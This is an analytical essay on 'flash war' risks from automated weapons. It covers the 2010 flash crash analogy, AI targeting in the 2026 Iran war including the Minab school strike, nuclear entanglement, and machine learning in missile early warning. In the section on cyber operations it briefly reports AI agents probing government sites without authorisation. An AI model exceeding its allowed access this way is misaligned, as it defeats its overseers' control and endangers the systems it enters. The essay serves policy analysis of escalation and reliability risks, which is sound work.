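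Kirilenko and colleagues also list rival explanations. Easley, Lopez and O'Hara found abnormal order flow hours before the crash. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index may have broken. The data company Nanex argued that the mutual fund's program had never submitted orders for immediate execution, which would make it an unlikely cause, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its sell orders were for immediate execution. In 2016 a London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to misleading other traders with E-mini orders that he meant to cancel. He was active on the day of the crash, but how much he contributed to it is still disputed.

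Writers on war tend to simplify this history. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton write that the regulators found high-frequency algorithms to be the "primary drivers". But CFTC and SEC staff described a stressed market, a badly chosen selling rule, fast traders that could hold few contracts, and firms that withdrew. The staff's account is more worrying for anyone testing military software, because each program could have passed a test on its own.

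### How the idea moved to war

Paul Scharre did more than anyone to apply the comparison with flash crashes to autonomous weapons. A former US Army Ranger, he led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on such weapons and now works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (CNAS, 2016), he applied Perrow's theory of normal accidents to these weapons but pointed out a difference. Everyone at a nuclear power plant wants it to run safely, while a military system has an enemy who will feed it false data, hack it or exploit its predictable behavior. The two sides' systems can also interact in ways that neither side has tested, because neither will share its software with the other.

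Scharre used the phrase "flash war" in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) and pointed out that battlefields have nothing like the circuit breakers of stock exchanges. In a later interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he described thousands of drones on both sides reacting faster than people can follow, though he expected this to take several decades. He is unsure how anyone would slow it down. A military that distrusts its machines may still have to speed them up if its rival does.

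The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2018), a digital-rights group, judged that the greatest risk of military AI was that deployed systems would interact in ways too complex to model. Brown and his co-authors add that a system built to win battles may escalate because each step improves its immediate chances, even if both sides end up worse off. That could happen, but the 2010 crash did not require an incentive of this kind. The fund's program was not designed to profit from a falling price, and it kept to its 9 per cent target.

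Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, used the term even more broadly in a fictional history of a limited nuclear exchange between the United States and China. In their story, neither side had deployed fully autonomous weapons, and leaders authorised the strikes themselves. Software that misleads leaders is a serious worry, but financial markets offer less guidance about it, because nobody was authorising trades in the fast part of the 2010 crash.

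### Testing the comparison

Trading programs place orders without human approval, and a flash war would require weapons that can act the same way. Many warships already have such defences, although Scharre notes that militaries have rarely used these automatic modes in combat. *AI and Autonomy in War*, a report from the American defence research organisation CNA, argues that popular fears ignore how armed forces use weapons, as one part of a larger process for deciding on force. It rates the risk from the most common concerns as low. However, it measures risk by civilian deaths and attacks on friendly forces, which does not settle how two rival states' machines would affect each other. Human approval can also fail to catch a machine's error. In 2003, an American Patriot crew accepted their system's mistake and shot down a British Tornado.

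A spiral also needs many rounds. Traders can resell the same contract all day, but a ship can fire each missile only once. If a ship carries 90 missiles, fires one in the first round and then fires 50% more in each round that follows, it runs out in the tenth round. Ammunition therefore limits the exchange, but only after the ship has fired everything it carries.

Trading programs interact so often that even very rare failures occur, while opposing military systems interact much less. A flash war could therefore be as likely per encounter as a flash crash and still not happen for decades. But exchanges and trading firms have learned from thousands of small failures, and militaries would have few chances to do so before a serious one.

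The best objection to the comparison is that a trade is complete as soon as the exchange matches two orders, whereas a missile has to fly to its target. The table compares a human who takes five minutes to decide with a machine that takes one second, assuming that each side waits for the attack to arrive before it responds. The supersonic missile travels at about one kilometre a second and the cruise missile at a quarter of that.

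| Attack | Travel time | Round with human decision | Round with machine decision | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar jamming | Almost none | 5 minutes | 1 second | 300 times |
| Supersonic missile, 30 km | 30 seconds | 5.5 minutes | 31 seconds | 11 times |
| Cruise missile, 300 km | 20 minutes | 25 minutes | 20 minutes | 1.25 times |
| Intercontinental missile | 30 minutes | 35 minutes | 30 minutes | 1.2 times |

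Automating the decision barely changes the pace of a long-range missile duel, but it greatly speeds up electronic warfare and close-range fighting. Cyberattacks can also move at machine speed, but only once the attacker has broken into the network, which may take months.

This argument is incomplete because a side can fire back before the missile lands. If each side's sensors detect launches and its software is allowed to respond immediately, both sides could launch most of their weapons while the first missile is still in the air. Flight time would then delay the damage but not the launches. A long flight protects people only if the decision to respond is left to a human, or if the weapons can be recalled.

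Markets can also recover from much of the damage of a flash crash. In 2010 the exchanges cancelled the worst trades the same day, and buyers attracted by the low prices pushed them back up. The sinking of a destroyer can't be reversed, and the deaths of its crew would create pressure to retaliate. These differences make a flash war more harmful than a flash crash, but not more likely.

The last two conditions are hard to meet together. Jamming matches the speed of trading best, but it stops when the transmitter is switched off, and engineers can repair many of the effects of a cyberattack. Missiles do permanent harm but usually travel more slowly. Short-range combat between drones and ships is both fast and irreversible, so it fits the comparison best. Jamming and hacking would do most harm indirectly, by blinding or misleading someone who controls slower and more destructive weapons.

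### Could enemies have a circuit breaker?

CME could halt trading in the E-mini for five seconds because every trade went through its computers. It also had an agreed measure of trouble, the price, and the halt gave no trader much of an advantage over another. Two countries at war have no shared system that could halt both sides' AI systems and no agreed measure of when to do it, and a pause could hurt whichever side is winning.

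Brown and his co-authors propose a treaty as the substitute. States would agree on an "escalation metric" based on factors such as growth in the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons in use. If the metric rose too fast, a circuit breaker in every side's military AI would suspend or reduce attacks, while surveillance kept running so that commanders could see what was happening. They cite the international body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent.

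They recognise that an aggressor could stay just under the threshold, and they accept that defenders might lose ground during a pause. Verification looks harder still. Inspectors can look for chemicals in a factory, but a government could remove a software limit once they had left. An attacker could also fake signs of escalation to freeze the other side's weapons. Even if nobody cheats, a threshold can provoke a rush to act before it trips. China dropped a market-wide circuit breaker within days of introducing it in January 2016, after regulators decided that investors were hurrying to sell before it closed the market.

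A state can build automatic limits on escalation into its own forces without a treaty. Its software might fire only at incoming weapons, stay within a fixed area, or stop after a set number of shots until an officer renews its authority. Such limits can work because, as in the booksellers' case, one side can bring the gain below one on its own. If Navy B fires three shots for every two it receives, the exchange still shrinks as long as Navy A fires fewer than two for every three it receives.

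Stopping at the limit would be the right response to an accident but possibly a disastrous one to a real attack, and Navy A's software may be unable to distinguish the two. An enemy who learned the limit could send one more missile than it allows, or jam the link to the officer who renews the authority to fire. The designers must therefore choose in advance whether the ship stops defending itself or keeps firing past the limit. In the 2010 flash crash, trading firms' separate safety pauses protected each firm but left everyone else with fewer buyers. A ship that stops firing may similarly leave a gap in its fleet's defences.

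Hotlines suit slower crises, because leaders need to know what has happened before they can explain it. In 1979, American officers took about six minutes to agree that a warning on their own screens was false. In that time, an exchange between machines with fifteen-second rounds would have gone through 24 rounds. A call could still stop a local clash from spreading if the line still works and the other leader believes that software was at fault. That leader might have doubts, since a government would also blame its software for a deliberate attack that it wanted to disown.

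An autonomous-incidents agreement would be meant to prevent the first shot. Its model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which CNAS (2021) cites as an example of rivals cooperating to avoid miscalculation. It required naval crews to keep clear of each other's formations and not to simulate attacks. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* argues for acting now, while AI is mature enough for military use but future systems can still be changed.

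Thomas Shugart describes a gap in the existing rules in *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024). In March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and struck it, causing its loss. Shugart argues that these manoeuvres would have broken the 1972 agreement if the drone had had a crew. In a report for CNAS (2024), he recommends defining in advance zones that armed uncrewed craft might have to avoid, finding ways to signal that an operator has lost control of one, and keeping nuclear weapons off them. Russia's Poseidon would break that last rule. He thinks the United States should consider adopting such principles alone if China refused to agree. In the full version of the report, he accepts that declarations do not create norms by themselves.

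None of this would restrain a government that had decided to attack. It might even help one, since a drone that signals a loss of control could be carrying out a planned probe, and a navy that held its fire out of courtesy would suffer for it. But the 1972 agreement had the same weakness, and both navies still found it useful because neither wanted a war to start by accident. An agreement on autonomous craft would do the most good in peacetime and early in a crisis, when crews still have reason to assume that a drone has strayed unintentionally.

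## How could a fast conventional fight between machines reach nuclear forces?

Opposing automated systems already meet in at least four kinds of fighting, and people still approve some of the actions in each. The table shows how people and machines usually divide the work. Armed forces keep many of the exact rules secret and change them as the danger changes.

| Kind of fighting | What software does by itself | What a human still approves |
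|---|---|---|
| Air and missile defence | Tracks and ranks incoming objects; in automatic mode, also fires | Each launch in semi-automatic mode; in automatic mode, only the use of that mode |
| Drones against drone defences | Steers towards a target, aims guns and interceptors | Usually the target, or the area in which to search for one |
| Electronic warfare | Recognises signals, chooses frequencies and jamming methods | When and where to jam |
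| Cyber operations | Detects and blocks intruders; some malware copies itself between networks | Offensive operations, but not every computer that malware reaches |

### Where machines already meet

Air and missile defence is highly automated but leaves little room for escalation between machines, because a missile cannot respond when a Patriot battery destroys it. The danger is that the battery will hit something else, such as a crewed aircraft.

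The 2026 war with Iran included an apparent example, but it seems to have been caused by a pilot's error rather than a faulty missile battery. Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March, during Iranian attacks, and all six crew members survived. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, blamed a mistake by Kuwaiti air defences. According to Air Data News, preliminary findings suggest that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter shot down all three.

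In another failure in Kuwait, an Iranian drone evaded the defences and killed six American soldiers, according to an army investigation reported in ABC News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* (2026). A commander who wants to prevent such losses will want defences to fire sooner, which makes them more likely to hit a friendly aircraft.

Drones depend on a radio link to their pilots, and in Ukraine jamming cuts the link so often that developers have added software to keep a drone on course for a target the pilot has picked. Once the link fails, the pilot can't call the drone off. SIPRI notes that autonomy is especially valuable in electronic warfare because these links may fail. One side's jamming therefore gives the other a reason to rely less on human control, although this response takes months of engineering and funding.

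Electronic warfare is the clearest case of machines reacting to machines. A radar changes frequency, a jammer detects the change and follows, and the cycle can repeat many times a second. This loop changes only frequencies and gives neither machine authority to attack a new target, so the fight escalates only if a person or another program treats the jamming as the start of an attack.

Cyber operations can escape their creators' control even if the other side does not react. In 2017 Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine with a program called NotPetya, which spread to companies around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage, by a White House estimate. An intruder might also not belong to a government. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that its AI agents had probed American government sites without authorisation. A state that found such an agent in its networks during a crisis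 could blame its enemy.

### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 targets hit in the first 38 days, or about one every four minutes. Officers had more than 86 seconds for each target because staff had prepared targets in advance and different teams could work in parallel.

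The main American system was Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how it combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Commanders can ask it to list targets of a particular type, such as missile batteries or communications nodes, and rank them by importance. It then suggests which unit should attack and with what weapons. After an attack it can review the damage reports and draw up a new list within minutes. Officers were supposed to review every target before a strike order went out.

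Accounts differ on how much a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, contributed to this. Palantir and the military had added Anthropic's model, Claude, to Maven in late 2024. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But according to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that the Pentagon had used AI in Iran most notably to support intelligence analysis and planning. They also said nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon.

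Less is public about how Israel and Iran used AI. Singer writes that Israel used it to analyse its own forces and possible targets, as the United States did, and that Iran used it to help track and target everything from tankers to American helicopters.

He also describes a contest in which Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before circling American drones could find and destroy them. One military analysis called it a "90-second war", though it lasted for months. It had some of the speed of a flash war but did not grow, because each successful American strike left Iran with fewer weapons to fire.

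### The school in Minab

On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The building had once been part of a neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. By 2017, new walls and entrances had separated the school from the base, but the main American target database still listed the school as a military site.

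An American analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool that was not linked to that database. The site entered Maven with its old label, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. They said some of Central Command's staff had relied too much on Maven's AI and had expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

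Other safeguards had weakened too. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm, reducing Central Command's team from ten people to one. No member of such a team reviewed the site before the strike. In *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (Associated Press, 2026), a former member of a Pentagon office for protecting civilians says the list of sites American forces must not strike was well known to be out of date.

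Early accounts put less weight on AI. In March, officials told the New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently did not play a decisive part in choosing the target. These accounts are compatible with the later one, since people failed to correct the label and others then trusted software to catch the mistake. Such trust would be automation bias, but the evidence comes from anonymous officials describing an unpublished report. In October, Pentagon officials were planning to withhold that report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

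Palantir has since added a function that looks for reasons to reject a target. A test by Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, gives some reason to doubt that current models would do this well. Vals showed several models satellite photographs from 2024 and 2025 in which a wall separated the school from the base, and asked them to mark military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 did worst, marking the school in 69 per cent of trials when told the images were real, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). However, the models may behave differently when asked to find reasons to reject targets, and the test provides no evidence that any of them contributed to the strike.

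### Did machines escalate the war?

No public account traces an escalation in this war to machines reacting to each other. Singer finds no link between the use of AI in the war and the scenarios nuclear researchers fear.

A flare-up in November 2026, seven months after a ceasefire had ended the main campaign, followed a more familiar pattern, in which the exchange took days and both governments gave reasons for what they did. Iran attacked American radars in Bahrain three times in five days. The attacks followed American strikes on Iranian communications towers, according to Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*, and Iran said it was responding to American drones in its airspace. After the third attack, American jets hit a missile site on Iran's Qeshm Island. An American official called the strike self-defence, according to The Vanguard USA's *U.S. Jets Strike IRGC Missile Site on Iran's Qeshm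 Island* (2026).

Governments do not publish their software's logs, so interactions between machines may have gone unreported, both in the war with Iran and when India and Pakistan sent drones at each other in May 2025. The war with Iran also could not show how both sides might take the last steps towards nuclear use, because Iran has no nuclear weapons.

### When a conventional target is also a nuclear one

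James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explained in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) how a conventional war could reach nuclear forces without either side wanting it to. His main concern was the satellites, radars and communications links that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An enemy in a conventional war has good reasons to attack them. Acton identified three ways in which such an attack could lead to nuclear use:

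- **Misinterpreted warning:** The victim thinks the attacker is preparing to use nuclear weapons, when the attacker only wants an advantage in the conventional war.
- **Damage-limitation window:** The victim plans to limit the harm from any nuclear war by destroying or intercepting enemy missiles. It fears that it will soon lose the sensors it needs for this, so it acts while it still can.
- **Crisis instability:** The victim fears that it is about to lose its ability to retaliate, so it uses its nuclear weapons first.

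The damage-limitation window is the least intuitive, because the victim may correctly believe that the attacker does not yet plan to use nuclear weapons. A hotline call to clear up a misunderstanding would not remove this pressure.

The clearest case is American early-warning satellites, which detect both conventional and nuclear missiles. SIPRI notes that they can trigger missile defences, and in January 2020 they helped warn American troops in Iraq of an Iranian missile attack. An enemy that wanted its conventional missiles to get through would therefore have a reason to blind these satellites, which the United States also needs to detect a nuclear attack.

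Russia's Iskander system launches short-range missiles that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and radar cannot show which kind a missile in flight is carrying. The context usually makes it clear. Russia has fired many conventional Iskanders at Ukraine, and nobody has responded as if one were nuclear. The ambiguity may matter more for launchers on the ground, because an army that destroys them to protect its airfields could also be destroying part of Russia's nuclear force.

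The United States has nuclear-capable stealth bombers that it also uses for conventional attacks on ships. An enemy that sees them take off cannot tell whether they are carrying nuclear weapons. If it destroys them on the runway, it weakens America's nuclear forces, whatever its reason for attacking.

A hacker who enters an early-warning network to steal information may look the same as one preparing to disable it. Acton therefore argued that a state could mistake spying for the start of a destructive attack. SIPRI gives the example of a sophisticated AI-assisted cyberattack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear weapons. The victim might respond as if the attacker had attacked its nuclear deterrent.

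### How could a nuclear command link get onto a target list?

Suppose a commander fighting a nuclear-armed enemy wants to disrupt its air defences and uses a program like Maven to find the communications nodes whose loss would do the most damage.

1. The software ranks the nodes by how much traffic they carry and how many units depend on them. A node that serves both air defences and nuclear forces may rank higher than one that serves air defences alone.
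2. The database calls it a "communications node". It does not mention the nuclear role, because the enemy has kept that secret or because an analyst recorded it in another system.
3. Reviewers check that the target is military, that its location is right and that the strike will not kill too many civilians. It passes all these checks.
4. The commander approves a list with hundreds of entries, and the node is destroyed a few hours later.

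Everyone in this example has followed the rules, and a human has approved every target. Staff could have made the same mistake with paper maps, but automation adds to the risk by making the target list longer and leaving less time to ask what else a site does.

Length alone makes a big difference. American forces struck more than 2,000 command-and-control targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran. Suppose that 1 per cent of a similar list in a nuclear-armed country, or 20 sites, also served nuclear forces, and that reviewers had a 90 per cent chance of catching each one. The chance that at least one would stay on the list would be

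1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88, or 88 per cent.

If reviewers caught each site with 99 per cent probability, the chance of missing at least one would still be 18 per cent. These numbers are illustrative. American intelligence agencies probably know Russia's and China's nuclear sites far better than they knew one school in Minab, and planners for a war with either country would worry about escalation from the start. The assumption that errors are independent is also questionable, because one omission in the database could affect several sites.

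*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026) applies a lesson from Minab to nuclear early warning, where officers might also trust an AI assessment without checking the intelligence behind it. Minab is a closer parallel to target lists than to early warning, because the error there came from an old label. Warning sensors detect what is happening now, and a second sensor can check them.

Commanders could keep a separate list of nuclear-linked sites that software must never recommend as targets, and require special permission to attack them. The no-strike list that should have protected the school was out of date, and a list of nuclear-linked sites would be harder to maintain. A school can be recognized by features such as murals and a football pitch, but an enemy does not reveal which sites are linked to its nuclear forces.

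### The fear of losing the ability to retaliate

AI could also create nuclear danger before anyone attacks, by making a state doubt that it could retaliate after a first strike. This could happen even if the state's nuclear weapons and command links are fully separate from its conventional forces. Missiles on lorries and submarines survive mainly because the enemy doesn't know where they are. AI might help find them by searching satellite images, radio signals and sonar recordings much faster than analysts can.

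In a crisis, a state that believed its nuclear weapons were vulnerable might move launchers out of their garrisons and send submarines to sea. This makes the weapons harder to destroy, but it can look like preparation for an attack. The state might also authorize field commanders to use nuclear weapons if they lost contact with the capital, so more people could start a nuclear war by mistake. If neither measure seemed enough, the state might launch its weapons before they could be destroyed.

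States can also respond in peacetime by building more nuclear weapons. SIPRI thinks China is probably expanding its nuclear arsenal partly because it worries that increasingly autonomous American conventional weapons could threaten its deterrent. A bigger arsenal might encourage rivals to build more too, but it would give China less reason to fire early in a crisis.

### Could AI really find them?

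The most far-reaching claims are about submarines. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with two former American officials who worked on arms control, raises the possibility that AI could make the oceans "transparent". Radio waves and light do not travel far through seawater, so navies rely mainly on sound to find submarines. Modern missile submarines are very quiet, and their noise soon fades into the background of waves, shipping and animals. AI may be able to pick out a weaker signal than a human can, but it still needs some signal.

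A brief detection doesn't help an attacker for long either. A day after being detected, a submarine moving at 5 knots can be anywhere within about 220 kilometres of that position, an area of roughly 155,000 square kilometres. The attacker would need to follow every submarine at sea continuously, or find them all again shortly before the attack. Uncrewed vessels might make that cheaper, but the defender could detect them, sink them or lure them away with decoys.

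Mobile missiles on land are easier to photograph but still hard to destroy. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft flew many sorties looking for Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, and the US Air Force's official survey could not confirm that they had destroyed any. Sensors and drones have improved greatly since then, but Iran was still launching drones at American forces in November 2026, more than eight months after the war began. Long-range nuclear missiles are harder to hide than drones, but American aircraft would have far less freedom to operate over Russia or China than they had over Iran.

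False positives are another obstacle. Software might recognise 99 per cent of missile launchers but mistake 1 per cent of other large lorries for launchers. If it searched for 100 launchers among 100,000 lorries, it would flag 99 launchers and about 1,000 ordinary lorries. Analysts could narrow the list with other evidence, but the launchers would be moving in the meantime. Their crews could also hide in tunnels, put out decoys, stay off the radio and move when no satellite is overhead.

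A disarming strike also has to succeed almost completely. If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each of 50 launchers, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of destroying all of them is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08, or 8 per cent.

On average, between two and three missiles would survive. Few leaders would accept those odds if each surviving missile could destroy a city. However, the outcomes might not be independent, because a flaw in how a country hides its launchers could expose all of them together. A country with few launchers and few roads has less room for error.

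The fear can be dangerous even if the technology does not work. A government cannot inspect its rival's algorithms, and the rival may exaggerate what they can do. Singer recalls the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. A state that wrongly believed its rival could find its submarines could similarly disperse its nuclear weapons or delegate the authority to use them. The attacker might also overestimate its chances of a successful first strike.

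### Would states stop at the nuclear threshold?

The main objection to this argument is that leaders see nuclear use as different from any other escalation and stop short of it. The historical record strongly supports this objection, since nuclear-armed states have lost several conventional wars since 1945 without using nuclear weapons.

Ukraine's attacks on Russia are stronger evidence, because they hit nuclear forces directly. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar near Armavir in southern Russia. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled more than a hundred small drones into Russia on lorries and used them to attack air bases, destroying or damaging bombers that could carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine had a conventional reason for the raid, because Russia was using such bombers to launch cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities.

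Even before the Armavir attack, Russia had said in its published nuclear doctrine that it might use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked sites that its nuclear forces needed in order to respond. In November 2024, it revised the doctrine to put more emphasis on air attacks, explicitly including drone attacks. Russia still did not use nuclear weapons after the 2025 raid. Such a doctrine gives a leader an option and a way to threaten enemies, but does not oblige the leader to act.

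In inadvertent escalation, only the victim knows where the line is, whereas the objection assumes that both sides do. The commander who destroyed the communications node thought the war was still entirely conventional. The enemy's leader, who has just lost contact with some missile units, may think that a nuclear attack is about to begin. That leader can believe that using nuclear weapons would be terrible and still use them, thinking that the other side is about to do the same.

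Ukraine's raids are limited evidence about this situation. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to fear that a Ukrainian nuclear strike would follow the attack on the radar. If American missiles had destroyed the radar in a war between Russia and NATO, Russia's leaders would have had to consider what the United States might be trying to hide. They would also have had less time to find out whether other radars and command links were failing at the same time.

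Early-warning radars can look like ordinary military targets, as Iran's drone attack on American radars in Bahrain shows. Iran claimed to have destroyed an early-warning radar, while Central Command said that it had intercepted both drones. AND Magazine's *Morning Brief* (2026) reported that analysts thought Iran was probably trying to weaken American air defences. No public evidence shows that this radar helped warn of nuclear attack. If a nuclear-armed enemy had attacked one that did, the same conventional motive would have been much harder to recognise.

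Acton thought the most feasible first step toward reducing this danger was for each state to make its own military planners take entanglement seriously. States could also tell their rivals which sites serve nuclear forces and must be left alone. That would make accidents less likely, but it would give an enemy planning a disarming strike a list of what to hit first. It would also tempt governments to list ordinary command posts to protect them.

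## Would AI in early warning cause more false alarms or fewer?

AI would probably reduce how many false detections warning officers have to examine. But it could make a false warning of nuclear attack more likely, or harder to recognise, if one program interprets the data from every sensor. The result depends at least as much on what other information the officers can see as on the software's accuracy.

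### What software does now

US Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false ones for every real one, according to *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023). Those figures imply five or six real launches a month. The rest are "false tracks", signals that at first look like they might come from a missile. Officers routinely dismiss them, so a false track is much less serious than a false alarm of attack.

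The defence company Northrop Grumman has developed software for the Space Force to sort these tracks. It uses machine learning to compare dozens of features, such as motion, speed and altitude. In a study of more than 100,000 tracks, this approach could remove 80 per cent of the false tracks without discarding any real ones. In normal operations, that would leave about 240 false tracks for every real launch.

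The perfect score on real missiles may be weaker evidence than it sounds. If the study had the same mix of tracks as normal operations, only about 83 were real missiles. A system that kept all 83 could still miss up to about 3.5 per cent of real missiles, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The developers may have added extra real launches, which would make the result stronger.

Descriptions of the software also differ on what happens to a doubtful track. Sodders writes that it would reduce the false events "presented to operators". But John Stengel of Northrop told C4ISRNET that the system would mark a track as probably false and still show it to a person. If the software wrongly marks a real missile as false, an officer can correct the mistake only if the track is still shown.

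The Space Force planned to put the software into service by early 2025, but public sources do not confirm that it did. In September 2025, a warning squadron in Colorado accepted a new data-processing system called FORGE. Space Operations Command said FORGE made satellite warning faster and more accurate, but that does not show that the system uses machine learning.

In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the American armed forces, asked companies for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine" that would combine live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). The system should produce results within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. It would attach a confidence score to each alert.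 An analyst could check the alert, a human could supervise the process, or the alert could go straight to automated command systems. The request covers space and missile threats in general, so it does not show that the Pentagon plans to automate its judgement of whether a nuclear attack is under way.

Much less is public about Russia and China. Both have early-warning satellites and large ground radars, and President Vladimir Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China build a missile-warning system. The Pentagon thinks China is moving towards launch on warning, which would make errors in that system more dangerous. Both countries invest heavily in military AI and need to distinguish missiles from other signals, so it is reasonable to infer that they use machine learning to process warning data. Russia has fewer warning satellites than the United States, and so fewer ways to check a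 mistake, which suggests it has more at stake in getting any such software right.

### How much should an officer believe an alarm?

Even a very good sensor will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is one in a million, and that a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm once every 1,000 days. These figures do not describe any real system.

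Over a billion such days, there would be 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would detect 990 of them. It would also give about a million false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore

990 ÷ (990 + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.

Suppose the system had a second sensor of the same quality, whose errors were independent of the first's. Both sensors would detect about 980 of the 1,000 attacks. They would both give a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days, or 1,000 times in all. When both report an attack, the chance that it is real is 980 ÷ 1,980, or about 50 per cent.

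In a crisis, the chance of an attack is higher even before any alarm. If it is 1 per cent that day, an alarm from a single sensor is about 91 per cent likely to be real.

| Sensors reporting an attack | Chance it is real, peacetime | Chance it is real, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1% | 91% |
| Two, with independent errors | 50% | 99.99% |
| Two, sharing a tenth of their false alarms | 1% | 99% |
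| Two, always wrong together | 0.1% | 91% |

The last row describes two sensors that feed one model, where every error comes from the model. The second sensor adds no evidence, although the officer sees two sources that agree. Even a small overlap in errors removes most of the benefit of a second sensor. If only one false alarm in ten affects both sensors, the peacetime figure falls from 50 per cent to 1 per cent.

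Better software could make a warning system worse if it causes sensors to give false alarms together. Suppose machine learning removes 80 per cent of each sensor's false alarms, reducing them from one every 1,000 days to one every 5,000. If the errors remain independent, both sensors will be wrong on the same day only once in 25 million days, compared with once in a million before. But if one model processes both sensors' data, and 5 per cent of the remaining false alarms affect both, joint false alarms would occur about once in 100,000 days, ten times as often as before machine learning was introduced.

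The crisis figures also depend on how likely an attack was before the alarm, which no sensor can measure. A leader who puts that chance at 1 per cent will think a single alarm is 91 per cent likely to be real. If the true chance was one in 10,000, the right figure is 9 per cent. Better sensors would reduce the effect of this mistake, but they would not correct the leader's initial estimate.

### How AI could make warning more reliable

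The simplest benefit of AI is distinguishing missiles from everything else more accurately. Stengel points out that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, and the United States is adding sensors. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) describes a programme to detect and track missiles from low Earth orbit. At the rate Sodders gives, Space Force personnel already face about nine potential events an hour. An 80 per cent cut would reduce that to about two, leaving more time for the ambiguous ones.

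Software could also look for faults in the warning system itself. In the false alarm of November 1979, the screens showed missiles that the sensors had not detected. A program that constantly compared the screens with the sensor data could have flagged the conflict in seconds. That check needs only a fixed rule, and NORAD added something similar after the alarms of 1980. Machine learning would be more useful against faults that nobody anticipated, because it can learn what normal data look like and flag data that differ.

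AI could also look for innocent explanations for an alert. An article in War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical algorithm that gives leaders strong evidence that an alert is false and advises restraint. Such a program could compare a satellite's detection with the position of the sun, which might have helped in 1983, or with notices of planned rocket launches. It could make these checks while the officers were still assembling their conference call.

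A program that searches only for reasons to doubt an alarm would also dismiss some real attacks. A country with missile submarines at sea could still retaliate after that error, but a country that depends on launching its missiles before they are destroyed would find the error much harder to accept and might not trust the program during an alarm.

This evidence fits Messmer's (2025) view in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that AI in early warning could help prevent nuclear escalation, but only if governments understand the risks better.

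### How it could make warning worse

There has never been a nuclear missile attack, so developers have no data from one. They can use missile tests, space launches and conventional missiles fired in wars, and they can simulate the rest. The wars in Ukraine and Iran have produced many launches, but none resembled hundreds of long-range missiles flying towards the United States. Ordinary events happen every day, so engineers can measure how often their software mistakes them for missiles, but they can't measure how well it would recognise a large attack. No test in service could show that false joint warnings occur less than once in a million days, which is about 2,700 years.

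Unfamiliar conditions caused two of the best-known Cold War false alarms, when a radar picked up the moon in 1960 and satellites picked up reflected sunlight in 1983. Machine learning would not remove this problem, because a model tends to be least reliable when the data differ from its training examples. Stengel says developers must add new foreign weapons to the training data as they appear. But an enemy may keep a new missile secret until the missile is used. Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) treats some risks of using machine learning in nuclear systems as inherent in the technology.

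Deliberate deception is harder to plan for than natural causes of false alarms, such as the moon. An enemy could try to make an attack look harmless, and a third party could try to make something harmless look like an attack. The American rule that two kinds of sensor must agree is a good defence, but a model that combines their data could weaken it, because a deceiver might then need to fool only the model.

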